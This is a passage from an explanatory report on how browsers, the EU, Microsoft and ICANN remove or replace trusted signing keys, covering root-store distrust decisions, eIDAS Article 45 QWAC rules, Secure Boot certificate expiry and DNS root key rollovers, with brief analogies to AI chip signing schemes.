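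On 30 May 2025 Google announced that it would remove two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. From version 139, Chrome would reject their certificates if the earliest SCT was dated after 31 July 2025. Google gave the same reasons for both, citing a pattern of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments, and the absence of tangible, measurable progress" after incidents that were already public. It called this a "loss of integrity" and concluded that continued public trust was no longer justified.

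The announcement named no incident and did not mention a forged certificate, a stolen key or an attack. It also did not distinguish one company's failings from the other's. The evidence may well be in Bugzilla, but a reader would have to find it there and guess which parts persuaded Google. Mozilla's investigators were more helpful in 2016, when they published a list of WoSign's faults with the evidence for each.

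Websites had 62 days before the cut-off. A customer who got a new certificate in July could have postponed the change for up to 398 days, until early September 2026. Google let website operators simulate the cut-off by starting Chrome with a special setting. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), the notice on a public mailing list, warned that the two CAs had to keep following the rules until their roots were gone. Otherwise, Google might speed up the removal or restrict which names they could sign for.

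Google appointed no successor to either company and told their customers to choose another CA from Chrome's list. This is usual on the web, where many CAs can do the same job and a website needs the approval of only one.

SSL Insights' *Chrome Root Store Policy v1.6*, a page on a certificate vendor's website, says that Google decided in 2024 to remove Entrust, a better-known CA, "after years of documented compliance failures". Another CA, Sectigo, took over Entrust's business, much as DigiCert had taken over Symantec's. By April 2026 Sectigo was responsible for two of Entrust's roots, and in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* Ben Wilson of Mozilla (2026) announced that Firefox would stop accepting them for websites. He directed their users to Sectigo's own roots, which had been in Firefox since 2023.

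None of this affected the companies' standing in the Forum. Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom were both still on the working group's list in November 2026, and the Forum recorded a Chunghwa Telecom employee as attending its meeting on 22 October. A CA can therefore vote on the rules for website certificates more than a year after Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from it.

### Removing keys because they are old

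Most removals of roots from browsers are scheduled. Under version 1.8 of Chrome's policy, Google removes a root once its key is more than 15 years old. Roots with keys from 2006 and 2007 were due for removal around 15 April 2026, and those with keys from 2008 and 2009 are due a year later. Google should clear the backlog by April 2029, and each later root will have its own 15-year limit.

Google first proposed a limit of seven years. According to its *Moving Forward, Together*, Google raised this to 15 after hearing from the CAs and studying how long new roots take to reach most devices. Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for websites, for similar reasons. A new root takes two or three years to get into the main root stores, and customers need time to move at the end, which leaves about ten years of normal use. Mozilla also points out that many old keys predate present standards.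 For example, the Baseline Requirements, which require an auditor to watch a CA create its root key, did not exist until 2012.

Mozilla ended website trust for 14 root certificates in 2026, including three of DigiCert's. It is due to do the same for another 19 on 15 April 2027, including roots from GoDaddy and GlobalSign.

Chrome's policy also limits each owner to two roots in the store from 15 September 2027, not counting those already being phased out. Owners with more had until June 2026 to submit a plan naming the two they wanted to keep. Google can allow temporary exceptions to both limits. Having fewer roots leaves fewer keys for thieves to steal, but more websites will probably depend on each remaining key, so an emergency removal would be more disruptive.

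Under Chrome's policy, a CA replaces a root in stages. Before applying to add the new root, the CA must sign the new root's key with the old root's key. Copies of Chrome that no longer receive updates contain only the old root, and this cross-signature lets them verify certificates issued from the new one. Once Google has distributed the new root, the CA has 90 days to start issuing all new certificates from it. Chrome then applies an SCT cut-off to the old root and deletes it when its last certificates have expired. Google recommends that CAs request a replacement within five years of a root being added to the store, long before the 15-year limit.

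This works because the old key is still trustworthy when it is used to sign its successor. A thief who had already copied the old key could make an equally valid cross-signature for a different key. Replacing roots regularly also reduces the dependence on very old roots that delayed Symantec's removal.

### Firmaprofesional: a phase-out without a verdict

Google set the same kind of cut-off for Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, as for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, but for a different reason. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required every root in Chrome's store to serve websites only. Firmaprofesional's root also supported digital signatures, time stamps and smartcard logins. On 10 July, Google told the company that six of its intermediate certificates broke the rule and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional then searched its records and found a seventh certificate that broke the rule.

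According to the company's incident report, posted in Bugzilla by clopez (2026) under the heading *Firmaprofesional*, none of the seven had ever signed a website certificate. The company could not simply revoke them, because other services depended on them. It arranged for DigiCert to issue its customers' website certificates instead of asking for an exemption or offering a replacement root, and it finished the move by the end of August. At that point 948 website certificates from its own system were still in circulation, and Chrome would accept them until they expired.

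The report contains no accusation of dishonesty or unsafe issuance, and under Google's policy such a cut-off is a way to phase out a practice. But the company had twice confirmed that it would follow the new policy, and it had left three of Google's requests for comments or progress updates unanswered. It blamed itself for never turning its plans for separate roots into a schedule that met Google's deadline. Wilson's April notice also listed one of the company's newer roots for complete removal from Firefox. He grouped it with roots that were being removed because of their age or at the CA's request, and did not say which reason applied to it.

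Another Spanish CA, Izenpe, asked to postpone the removal of an old root. Google instead applied an SCT cut-off while Izenpe moved its website certificates to an outside provider.

Browser software can implement a phase-out and a removal for misconduct in the same way, with a line of code that sets a cutoff date. The difference matters if the CA wants to return. A CA whose root was too old or served too many purposes can apply with a new one, but Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock would also have to show that their conduct had changed, much as WoSign had to in 2016. An AI chip scheme would benefit from the same distinction, because governments would be less likely to resist routine retirement of a signer's key if it did not imply wrongdoing.

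### How far the root stores agree

Certificates that fail in even one browser are of little use to a website with a general audience, so it matters how often the browser makers disagree. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou compared their lists in *Certificate Root Stores* (2022). Microsoft's store had 432 root certificates, Apple's 159 and Mozilla's 158. Only 123 of the 503 different roots, about a quarter, were in all three stores.

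They then looked at certificates in use, with data from Censys, a service that scans the internet. Apple's store accepted 585,567 of them, Microsoft's 585,595 and Mozilla's 584,854. Microsoft alone accepted 26, Apple alone accepted one, and Mozilla alone accepted none. The researchers thought this was probably because a few large CAs, which all three companies accept, issue most certificates. The disagreements are mainly over CAs that few websites use.

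This is more reassuring for website owners than for users, because even a CA that issues almost no certificates can issue one for almost any site. Microsoft was the only one of the four big browser makers that trusted Fina, the CA that issued the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1. Purushothaman and his colleagues counted 61 government roots in Microsoft's store, 49 of which were in no other store. Microsoft's contracts limited some governments to their own national domains, but the researchers could not tell whether software enforced those limits.

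The 2022 root counts include some roots that browsers accept only for email or other purposes. The comparison was also made before Chrome's own list came into general use, and the age limits have since removed many old roots.

The lists are also not fully independent. Purushothaman and colleagues found that Android and Ubuntu, a version of Linux, took most of their lists from Mozilla, so they would often have repeated Mozilla's mistakes.

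Browser makers also don't always remove authorities at the same time. In late November 2026, more than a year after Chrome's cut-off for Netlock, Mozilla still listed Netlock's root among those it would remove in April 2027 because of their age. The same list included Firmaprofesional's old root, although the company had planned to ask browser makers to remove it by 19 October.

### Who checks the browser makers

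Outsiders can check much of what a root program does, because the rules and incident reports are public and anyone can search the certificate logs. They can also compare root programs, so a browser maker that removed a well-run CA out of spite would have to explain why the others had kept it. CAs can influence a policy before it takes effect, as they did when Google changed its seven-year limit to 15 years.

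The decision itself is less open. Google says it also uses an internal monitoring system to assess CAs, so part of its evidence may never become public. Purushothaman and colleagues found that Mozilla discussed applications on a public forum, while Microsoft published detailed requirements but kept the final decision to itself, and Apple published the least about how it chose. Even at Mozilla, Firefox's technical leadership settles disputes over the root store because these are decisions about product safety, as Google pointed out when it introduced Chrome's root program.

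Google has a commercial interest too. It runs a CA, Google Trust Services, which competes with the CAs that the Chrome team can remove. The Forum requires Google to choose one voting group, and it votes as a software maker, but Chrome's policy does not separate the two businesses in a comparable way. The known transfers do not suggest that Google has been removing competitors to benefit its own CA, since Entrust's roots went to Sectigo and Firmaprofesional's customers went to DigiCert. It is less clear where the customers of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock went. Wilson's notice mentions five Google roots in Firefox, and if Chrome's store is similar, the two-root limit will require Google Trust Services to give up some of its own roots.

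A more serious concern is that Google alone can usually put a CA out of the website business. A website can't choose its visitors' browsers, so it needs a CA that every major browser accepts. Any large root program can therefore shut a CA out, but Google can do so most easily because Chrome has the most users. The other programs can't overrule Google. Even if they keep the CA in their own root stores, few websites will buy a certificate that produces a warning in Chrome. Having several programs makes it more likely that one of them will remove a bad CA, but it gives almost no protection to a CA that one of them has treated unfairly.

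This arrangement is probably safer for users. A wrongly removed CA loses business, but its customers can get certificates elsewhere. A bad CA that stays can expose people who have never heard of it. The same reasoning would not hold if the removed signer were the only one that could keep a country's AI chips running. Chrome's policy gives a removed CA no right of appeal to anyone outside Google. European Union law already restricts browser makers' freedom to remove CAs for one class of certificates.

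## The EU's Article 45: a law that limits browsers' power to remove

European Union law limits browser makers' discretion over one type of certificate, the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). A QWAC links a website's domain to the company or person behind it, so visitors can see who runs the site. National authorities approve the issuers, and browser makers must recognise the certificates.

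The EU created QWACs in 2014 as part of its eIDAS Regulation, a law on electronic identification and trust services, but few websites adopted them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) revised that law and put new duties on browser makers in Articles 45 and 45a. Browser makers and security researchers had opposed the revision, largely because they feared it would let governments intercept encrypted traffic. The final text probably does not allow this, but it limits what a browser maker can do about an issuer it no longer trusts.

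### Government lists of approved issuers

Each member state designates a supervisory body or shares another state's. This body grants "qualified" status to CAs based in the country, and it can audit them and withdraw the status. Qualified CAs appear in a national trusted list, which is in effect a government-controlled root store.

Article 45 requires browser makers to recognise QWACs from these issuers and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years. Under paragraph 1b, QWACs "shall not be subject to any mandatory requirements" beyond those in the EU's own rules. But root programs add their own requirements whenever they find a new weakness.

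### What a browser maker can do about a suspect QWAC

Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures that conflict with these duties, with one exception for security problems. The exception works as follows:

1. The browser maker may take "precautionary measures" at once, without asking anyone. It must have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and the concerns must relate to an identified certificate or set of certificates.
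2. It must then notify four parties in writing without undue delay: the European Commission, the competent supervisory body, the issuer, and the website owner who holds the certificate. It has to explain its concerns and describe what it has done.
3. The supervisory body acknowledges the notice and investigates.
4. If the supervisory body withdraws the certificate's qualified status, the duty to recognise it ends. If it leaves the status in place, it must tell the browser maker so and request an end to the measures.

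Article 45a sets no deadline for the investigation, so a block could last for months before anyone asked the browser maker to lift it. The article also provides only for a request, not an order, and sets no penalty for refusing. A browser maker that refused could argue that its concerns were still substantiated, but it would be contradicting the body that the law appoints to judge them.

In a case like DigiNotar's, a browser maker could still have acted the same day, but it would have had to treat all of DigiNotar's certificates as the "identified" set, because nobody could list the forged ones. Article 45's wording seems to allow this.

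The exception is a much worse fit for removals based on poor conduct. Google removed Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock over repeated failures and broken promises, without citing a breach. It did call this a "loss of integrity", but it meant the companies' integrity, while Article 45a refers to the integrity of certificates. A browser maker that wanted to stop recognising a careless QWAC issuer would probably have to wait for a specific security problem or persuade the supervisory body to act.

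That body will normally be the one that approved the issuer. It may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or its government may depend on the issuer, as the Dutch government depended on DigiNotar.

### The objections

In March 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2022) published an open letter objecting that the original proposal would require browsers to accept QWACs regardless of their security or the policies under which CAs issued them. The dispute intensified in autumn 2023, as negotiators approached a final text. Mozilla (2023) and other companies warned in a joint letter that browser makers might have to accept CAs that root programs had rejected. More than 300 security experts signed a separate letter, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

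Critics mainly feared that governments would intercept web traffic. A government that controlled an approved CA could have it sign a false certificate for a bank's website, which the police could use to impersonate the bank and read its customers' traffic. If the law obliged browsers to accept the certificate for encrypted connections, users in every country would be exposed. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a page from the Last Chance for eIDAS campaign against the draft, describes this danger and argues that Article 45 would also stop browser makers from removing the CA.

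The critics also worried that the law would slow browser makers' response to attacks. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla pointed out that an attack can be over in less than a day, according to TechRadar's *The EU's quest to fix the internet*, and the campaign wanted an exemption that would leave browser makers free to respond. The final Article 45a largely meets this concern because it lets the browser maker act first and explain afterwards. EFF's summary, that browsers could not remove state-approved CAs "even if they are unsafe", therefore overstates the law the EU adopted, though it is more accurate once a supervisory body has decided that a certificate may keep its status.

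Both 2023 letters also objected to paragraph 1b on the grounds that it would turn the EU's minimum requirements into a maximum. Google began to require Certificate Transparency logging because earlier safeguards had failed, and it didn't need a legislator's permission. If paragraph 1b applies in full, a browser maker that discovers a comparable weakness in QWACs has to persuade the EU to change its standards before it can act.

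### The reply, and the case for public control

Bundesdruckerei, the German state-owned printing company whose subsidiary D-Trust issues QWACs, called part of the criticism "a serious misunderstanding". It argued that browsers would not be accepting unvetted issuers, because independent providers check each website owner's identity and QWACs undergo standardised controls at several levels.

This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody would vet the issuers, but it doesn't address cases in which the official vetting conflicts with a root program's judgement. For example, the EU's trusted list still included the French CA Certinomis after Mozilla had distrusted it. The blog post *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web* found Mozilla's concerns about Certinomis legitimate and doubted that the EU's regular audits were enough for web security. Such conflicts were not the norm, however.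 Of the 146 QWAC issuers' CA certificates in the post's count, 115 were in at least one root store.

A more persuasive argument for Article 45 is that a publicly accountable body should decide. The leading browser makers are American organisations, and a European CA that one of them removes has no outside body to appeal to. A supervisory body gets its powers from published law, and it must report to the Commission every year and investigate before asking a browser maker to reverse its decision. The blog post supported the EU's wish for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies, but questioned whether Article 45 was the best way to achieve it.

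Public accountability helps most when a browser maker has treated a CA unfairly and there is time to examine the facts. It helps less during an attack, or when the government that supervises the CA is responsible for the misuse.

### What the final text changed

The paragraph that the critics called a ceiling remained in the law. *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation*, a post from 16 November 2023, reproduces it in almost the same words as the law, along with the ban on measures contrary to Article 45.

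The important changes are in recital 65, part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose. In an earlier draft, quoted in security researcher Scott Helme's blog post *what the qwac*, browser makers were not to deny the authenticity of a QWAC that linked a domain to its owner. The final recital limits this duty to "the sole purpose" of attesting that link or confirming the owner's identity. It also states that the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they ensure web security, check domains and encrypt traffic.

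On this reading, a browser must display the identity in a valid QWAC but need not trust the issuer to secure a connection. However, the reading relies on a recital, which guides how a law is interpreted but does not create binding rules. Article 45 itself requires browser makers to "recognise" QWACs, and a court could interpret that word more broadly.

Later documents make a wider meaning less likely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which sets the technical standards for QWACs, repeats the recital's assurance about encryption. For browsers, it adopts *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), a specification from the European standards organisation ETSI. Under this specification, a browser first checks the connection by its own security rules. If that check fails, the browser does not go on to check the QWAC, and it can warn the user or refuse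 to open the site.

The critics' argument about interception was sound only if the duty covered encrypted connections, so ETSI's specification removes most of its force.

### One certificate or two

ETSI allows website owners to use a QWAC in two ways. In the simpler one, which it calls a 1-QWAC, a single certificate both secures the connection and identifies the owner. The issuer must then meet the requirements of both the browser's root program and the EU. If the browser maker removes the CA's root, the connection fails and the browser no longer displays the owner's identity.

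That result seems to conflict with paragraph 1b, because a 1-QWAC must meet browser makers' requirements as well as the EU's. ETSI accepts this and only recommends that browser makers show how any extra requirement benefits users' security and privacy. An issuer could still argue in court that the law overrides the specification.

The other method, a 2-QWAC, separates the two functions. The website has an ordinary certificate *t* from any CA that browsers accept, and a QWAC that cannot secure a connection. The owner makes a list *b* containing the hash *H*(*t*) and an expiry date, and signs it with the QWAC's private key:

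*s* = Sign(QWAC private key, *b*)

The browser displays the owner's identity only if all of these conditions hold:

- *t* passes the browser's own checks and leads to a root in its own store.
- The QWAC is in date, covers the site's domain, and leads to an issuer on an EU trusted list.
- Verify(QWAC public key, *b*, *s*) = valid, and *H*(*t*) is in *b*.

An intruder who got a false 2-QWAC for bank.example could not use it to intercept the bank's traffic, because the browser would still require an ordinary certificate from a CA it trusts. But a fraudster could register bank-login.example and obtain a genuine ordinary certificate for it. If a careless issuer then signed a QWAC that attributed the domain to the bank, the browser would show the bank's name on the fraudster's site, possibly beside an official EU trust mark. If the supervisory body then refused to withdraw the certificate's status,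 it would ask the browser maker to keep displaying the false name.

Ristić (2025), in *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, suggested that the 2-QWAC may exist because the major root stores do not accept many QWAC issuers as CAs. He doubted that many of these issuers wanted to be accepted, or that the root programs wanted to accept them. The 2-QWAC avoids that conflict, but the website owner has to manage two certificates and sign a new list whenever the ordinary certificate changes, which will be every few weeks once the 47-day limit takes effect.

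### When the duty takes effect

Article 45's duty on browser makers has probably legally existed since 20 May 2024, when the European Union's revised law entered into force, because the article gives them no later starting date. However, the duty covers only QWACs that meet the EU's requirements, and assessing them depends on standards that the Commission was supposed to adopt by 21 May 2025. The Commission adopted them on 16 December 2025 and set them to apply from 6 January 2027, to leave time for audits of the issuers. Until then, nobody can measure a browser's compliance against the final standards.

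Mozilla moved early to support QWACs. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support from Firefox 153, released on 21 July 2026. The change did not affect Firefox for Android, according to the Mozilla developer keeler in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. Mozilla had already added a QWAC display to Firefox Focus, its simpler mobile browser, in version 150.

Google's position is less clear. Chromium's *qwac.cc* (2025), a source file in version 139, can recognise both kinds of QWAC, but this is only one step towards displaying an identity. It is also unclear how far Apple and Microsoft had got by late 2026.

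### Kazakhstan's state certificate

Critics feared that EU governments might use Article 45 to intercept web traffic, which Kazakhstan had tried to do openly. In 2015 its government asked Mozilla to add a root certificate to its store, and Mozilla refused after learning that the state intended to intercept users' traffic. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate on their devices. Once installed, the certificate let the state present its own certificates for foreign sites and read traffic that users believed was private.

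The root had never been in a root store, so browser makers could not stop it by removing it from one. Browsers normally accept a root that the user has installed. In August 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple therefore blocked this certificate, even on devices where the user had installed it. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked that one too.

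Kazakhstan had no legal means of making foreign browser makers cooperate, but the EU has a much larger market and can impose legal obligations on the companies that do business in it. If Article 45 had covered encrypted connections, a browser maker that blocked a member state's interception certificate would have had to notify that state's supervisory body, which could then have asked it to lift the block.

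### State appointment and private removal

Browser makers' power to remove CAs protects users against a government that misuses one. Kazakhstan's government could not overrule the browser makers, and they did not have to wait for it to investigate itself. But the same power leaves a CA almost defenceless if a browser maker acts on weak evidence or in its own commercial interest.

Article 45a should discourage arbitrary decisions against a CA, because a browser maker has to state its concerns and a public body has to examine them. But that body belongs to the state that approved the CA. That state may have a reason to protect the CA, because it owns the CA, depends on it for public services or ordered the misuse itself.

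The EU's compromise is tolerable for security because identity and encryption can be separated. Governments decide who may vouch for a website owner's name, and browser makers decide whose certificates can secure a connection. An AI chip authorization can't be divided this way, because the chip either accepts a signer's signature or rejects it. A state with a veto over its own removal as a chip signer would also have more protection than Article 45a gives a CA, because nobody could suspend it even during an investigation.

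## Secure Boot and the DNS root key: replacing keys in systems already deployed

Removing a signer has no effect on a device until the device's list of trusted keys is updated. Google can change the list of roots in most copies of Chrome within a day, but many devices store their trusted keys in firmware, or in settings that nobody has looked at for years. In 2026 the operators of two such systems replaced old keys. Microsoft and the computer makers replaced the certificates that determine what software a Windows computer may start. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, replaced the key at the root of the domain name system. Nobody is known to have stolen any of the old keys, so the operators could plan the changes years ahead.

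### The keys in a computer's firmware

A computer runs firmware, software stored on its main board, before it loads an operating system such as Windows. Malware that starts at this stage, called a bootkit, can hide from antivirus programs because it runs before they do. Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, is meant to prevent this. The firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, and the boot loader then checks Windows.

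Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) and fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, the documentation of an update tool for Linux, describe four entries in the firmware that control what may start:

| Entry | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | The computer maker's public key | The holder of the platform key |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Public keys of Microsoft and often of the maker | The holder of the platform key |
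| Allowed list (DB) | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | The holder of any key exchange key |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Certificates and hashes of software that may not start | The holder of any key exchange key |

For a program *x*, let *A*(*x*) mean that the allowed list contains its hash or a certificate behind its signature, and let *F*(*x*) mean the same for the forbidden list. The firmware starts *x* only if

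*A*(*x*) is true and *F*(*x*) is false

Secure Boot needs the forbidden list because properly signed software can still be dangerous. BlackLotus, a bootkit discovered in 2023, used flaws in older boot loaders to get past Secure Boot on fully patched Windows 11 machines. This worked until Microsoft revoked those boot loaders' signatures, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026).

The computer's owner can also switch Secure Boot off. This is reasonable for a feature that protects owners from intruders, but the same option on an AI chip would defeat a control that the chip's owner might want to escape.

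### Expired certificates that still work

Until the replacement, all Windows devices with Secure Boot carried the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. These expired in three stages:

| What the old certificate was for | Entry | Expiry date | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | KEK | 24 June 2026 | One |
| Signing other companies' boot loaders and the firmware on add-on cards | DB | 27 June 2026 | Two, one for each purpose |
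| Signing the Windows boot loader | DB | 19 October 2026 | One |

Microsoft split the second certificate so that a machine that needs an add-on card's firmware doesn't also have to accept other companies' boot loaders. A planned replacement can therefore reduce what a key is allowed to do.

An expired Secure Boot certificate has no immediate effect, whereas an expired website certificate produces a browser warning. Arden White of Microsoft (2026) explained in an online discussion in March that the firmware ignores expiry dates and that machines would still start with the existing keys. The dates matter because Microsoft stops signing new updates with a key once its certificate has expired.

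A machine without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates after the old ones expire. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), the machine can no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot manager, changes to the allowed and forbidden lists, or fixes for flaws in the early start-up process. Expiry itself barely changes the machine's security, but the machine becomes less safe each time someone finds a flaw that Microsoft can't fix on it.

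Microsoft's procedure adds the new certificates without deleting the old ones, so an updated machine will still start software signed under the 2011 certificates unless the forbidden list blocks it. This keeps old recovery disks usable, but anyone who had secretly copied one of the 2011 signing keys could still use it against updated machines.

### A signature from every computer maker

Microsoft began replacing its Secure Boot certificates more than two years before the first was due to expire. In February 2024 it released the new certificate for the Windows boot loader as an optional update, according to Petri's *Microsoft Collaborates with OEMs to Update Windows Secure Boot Keys* (2024). It planned to start distributing the certificate more widely that April and to begin work on the key exchange key late in the year. Many PCs made since 2024 came with the new certificates installed, according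 to Microsoft's *Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*.

On a machine chosen for the update, a program that runs every 12 hours carries out these steps, which Microsoft lists in its guidance:

1. It adds the new Windows certificate to the allowed list.
2. If the list contains the old certificate for other companies' software, it adds the two successors.
3. It adds Microsoft's new key exchange key.
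4. It replaces the Windows boot manager with one signed under the new certificate, which takes effect at the next restart.

The order is important. If the new boot manager came first, the firmware would not recognise its signature and the computer would not start.

Microsoft could authorize the first two steps itself with its old key exchange key. It needed the computer makers for the third, because only the holder of a machine's platform key can change its key exchange keys. Each maker had to sign Microsoft's new key with its own platform key and send the result to Microsoft, which included it in Windows updates. According to Microsoft's guidance, if Microsoft had no signed version for a particular platform key, Windows would record an error instead.

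Every maker could therefore block the full replacement on its own machines, even by doing nothing. A maker that had gone out of business or lost its platform key could not help. Some machines also needed a firmware update before they could accept the new certificates, and makers may offer such updates only for models they still support. HP promised in February 2026 to have updates ready for all its supported PCs running Windows 11, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026).

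Some machines received the new certificates in the allowed list but not the new key exchange key. Such a machine can run a new boot manager but can't accept later additions to the forbidden list. In a discussion hosted by Microsoft (2026), one user asked how many security fixes a partly updated machine would miss. Past updates could give only a rough estimate, because the number depends on flaws that nobody has found yet.

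In April, the UEFI Forum (2026), the industry body responsible for the firmware standard, listed the "2011 Key rolling challenges" among the issues it wanted to address.

### Which machines were left behind

Windows 10 machines get the new certificates only if their owners have enrolled in Microsoft's extended security updates programme. Windows 10 still had 36% of the Windows market in January 2026, according to Statcounter figures cited in TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* (2026). Some of those owners had enrolled, so the share left out was smaller by an unknown amount. Administrators of Windows Server machines that lacked the new certificates had to manage the update themselves, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*.

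From April 2026, owners could check the state of their certificates on a Windows security screen, which showed a green or yellow badge. Microsoft added red for critical cases in May. But according to Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026), users could dismiss a yellow warning and administrators could accept the risk behind a red one, and either action turned the badge green. A green badge therefore didn't prove that the machine had the new certificates. The display was off by default on servers and company-managed computers, where Microsoft expected administrators to use other tools.

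Windows Latest reported that a "meaningful number" of devices were still yellow or red when the first certificate expired in June, but gave no figure. Microsoft said on 14 July that it would keep installing the new certificates over the coming months. It could do so because the firmware ignores expiry dates, so a machine will still accept an addition to the allowed list that Microsoft signed while the old key was in use.

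The last of the three certificates expired on 19 October. Twelve days later, WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) still described the effect as limited future protection, not a failure to start. There is little sign of disruption by December 2026, but this is almost no evidence of how many machines Microsoft reached, because the machines it missed also kept working. The number of machines still without the new certificates is not publicly known.

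### How the old DNS root key introduces the new one

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as bank.example into network addresses. A resolver, usually run by an internet provider or an employer, looks up the address for the user. The system's security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures so that a resolver can recognise false answers like those that probably sent Iranian users to an imitation of Google in 2011.

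The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the top level of the system. A resolver that checks them stores the public half of the root's key signing key (KSK) as its trust anchor. ICANN keeps the private half in hardware security modules and uses it about four times a year, in ceremonies attended by representatives of the internet community. At a typical ceremony, staff use the KSK to sign the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months, according to *Root KSK Ceremonies* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root.

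The root zone publishes its keys as a set. To introduce a new KSK, ICANN adds it to the set, *K*, and signs the whole set with the old one:

*K* = {old KSK, new KSK, working keys}

*s* = Sign(old private key, *K*)

Resolvers that follow the RFC 5011 standard don't accept the new key immediately. *Rolling the root key* (2026), an article from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, quotes the rule. A resolver must wait 30 days, or until its first copy of the key set containing the new key would have expired, whichever is longer. It must also receive the new key in at least two validly signed sets. If a validly signed set arrives without the key during the wait, the wait starts again. This gives ICANN time to notice a key it did not add.

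ICANN allowed far more than 30 days for its second replacement. IANA gave software makers the new key, KSK-2024, in July 2024 to ship with their products (*IANA's Update to DNSSEC trust anchors (2024)* describes the plan). The key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers could trust it from 10 February, but ICANN waited until October 2026 to rely on it. Three months after the switch, ICANN marks the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to stop trusting it.

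Learning the key automatically can still fail. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warned Czech operators that a resolver may lose its stored keys when they move it to another machine or update it. After the switch, a resolver without the new key can't verify signed answers, and its users get errors instead of addresses.

### The postponement of 2017

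The first replacement of the root key was due on 11 October 2017. Some resolvers report to the root servers which key signing keys (KSKs) they trust. Before the switch, ICANN saw reports that it could not explain and postponed the change by a year to evaluate them. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) describes these reports as "confusing signals".

Even an accurate count of unready resolvers would not have shown how many people were at risk, because a resolver may serve anything from a single test machine to a whole country's mobile phones. Huston points out in *Measuring the KSK Roll* that users often have more than one resolver configured. If one fails after the switch, a user's device may get its answer from another.

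ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, used the extra year to contact software developers who had not updated the key in their programs. They also contacted operators whose resolvers did not seem to be using the new key, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

ICANN switched to the new root key at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018. Resolvers keep a copy of the root's key set for up to 48 hours, so failures could appear gradually over two days. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) shows the old signature disappearing over that period. On 15 October, ICANN reported in *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) that it had found no significant number of users with lasting problems and no reason to reverse the change.

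There were some failures. Arends's *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* lists one very minor report to ICANN, fewer than ten on mailing lists and social media, and two internet outages that the change might have caused, at eir in Ireland and at Consolidated Communications in Vermont. Nobody can tell whether the change would have gone worse on the original date. The delay did little harm because the old key was still safe, but ICANN could not have risked waiting a year if someone had been using a stolen copy.

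### October 2026

ICANN nominally aimed to replace the key every five years, but eight years passed between replacements. The delay had two causes, according to slides from an ICANN talk at NOG.fi, a meeting of Finnish network operators. The pandemic prevented community representatives from travelling to ceremonies in 2020 and 2021. ICANN then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware modules holding it were nearing the end of their life. Requiring several people to attend in person makes secret misuse of a key harder, but it also allows a travel ban to delay a replacement.

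According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys had adopted KSK-2024 by July 2026, three months before the switch. ICANN found nearly the same pattern before the successful change of 2018. Fewer than 5% of these resolvers were still unready, but the count excluded resolvers that sent no reports.

The switch took place on schedule at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later ICANN announced that it had completed the change but had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, summarises the announcement. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

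### Why a stolen key can't introduce its successor

In both replacements, the device accepted a new key because a key it already trusted had signed it. Similarly, a CA following Chrome's policy signs its new root's key with the old one. This works only as long as nobody else has the signing key.

Suppose a device stores a single public key, *P*, and a thief has copied the private half. The owner tells the device to trust a new key, *P*₁, and the thief tells it to trust another, *P*₂:

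*m*₁ = "trust *P*₁", *s*₁ = Sign(old private key, *m*₁)

*m*₂ = "trust *P*₂", *s*₂ = Sign(old private key, *m*₂)

The device then finds that

Verify(*P*, *m*₁, *s*₁) = valid and Verify(*P*, *m*₂, *s*₂) = valid

Before the theft, a valid signature was enough because only the owner could have made such a message. Now the thief can sign one too, and adding a date or serial number doesn't help because the thief can write those as well. If the device accepts whichever message arrives first, the thief has the advantage, since the owner may not yet know about the theft.

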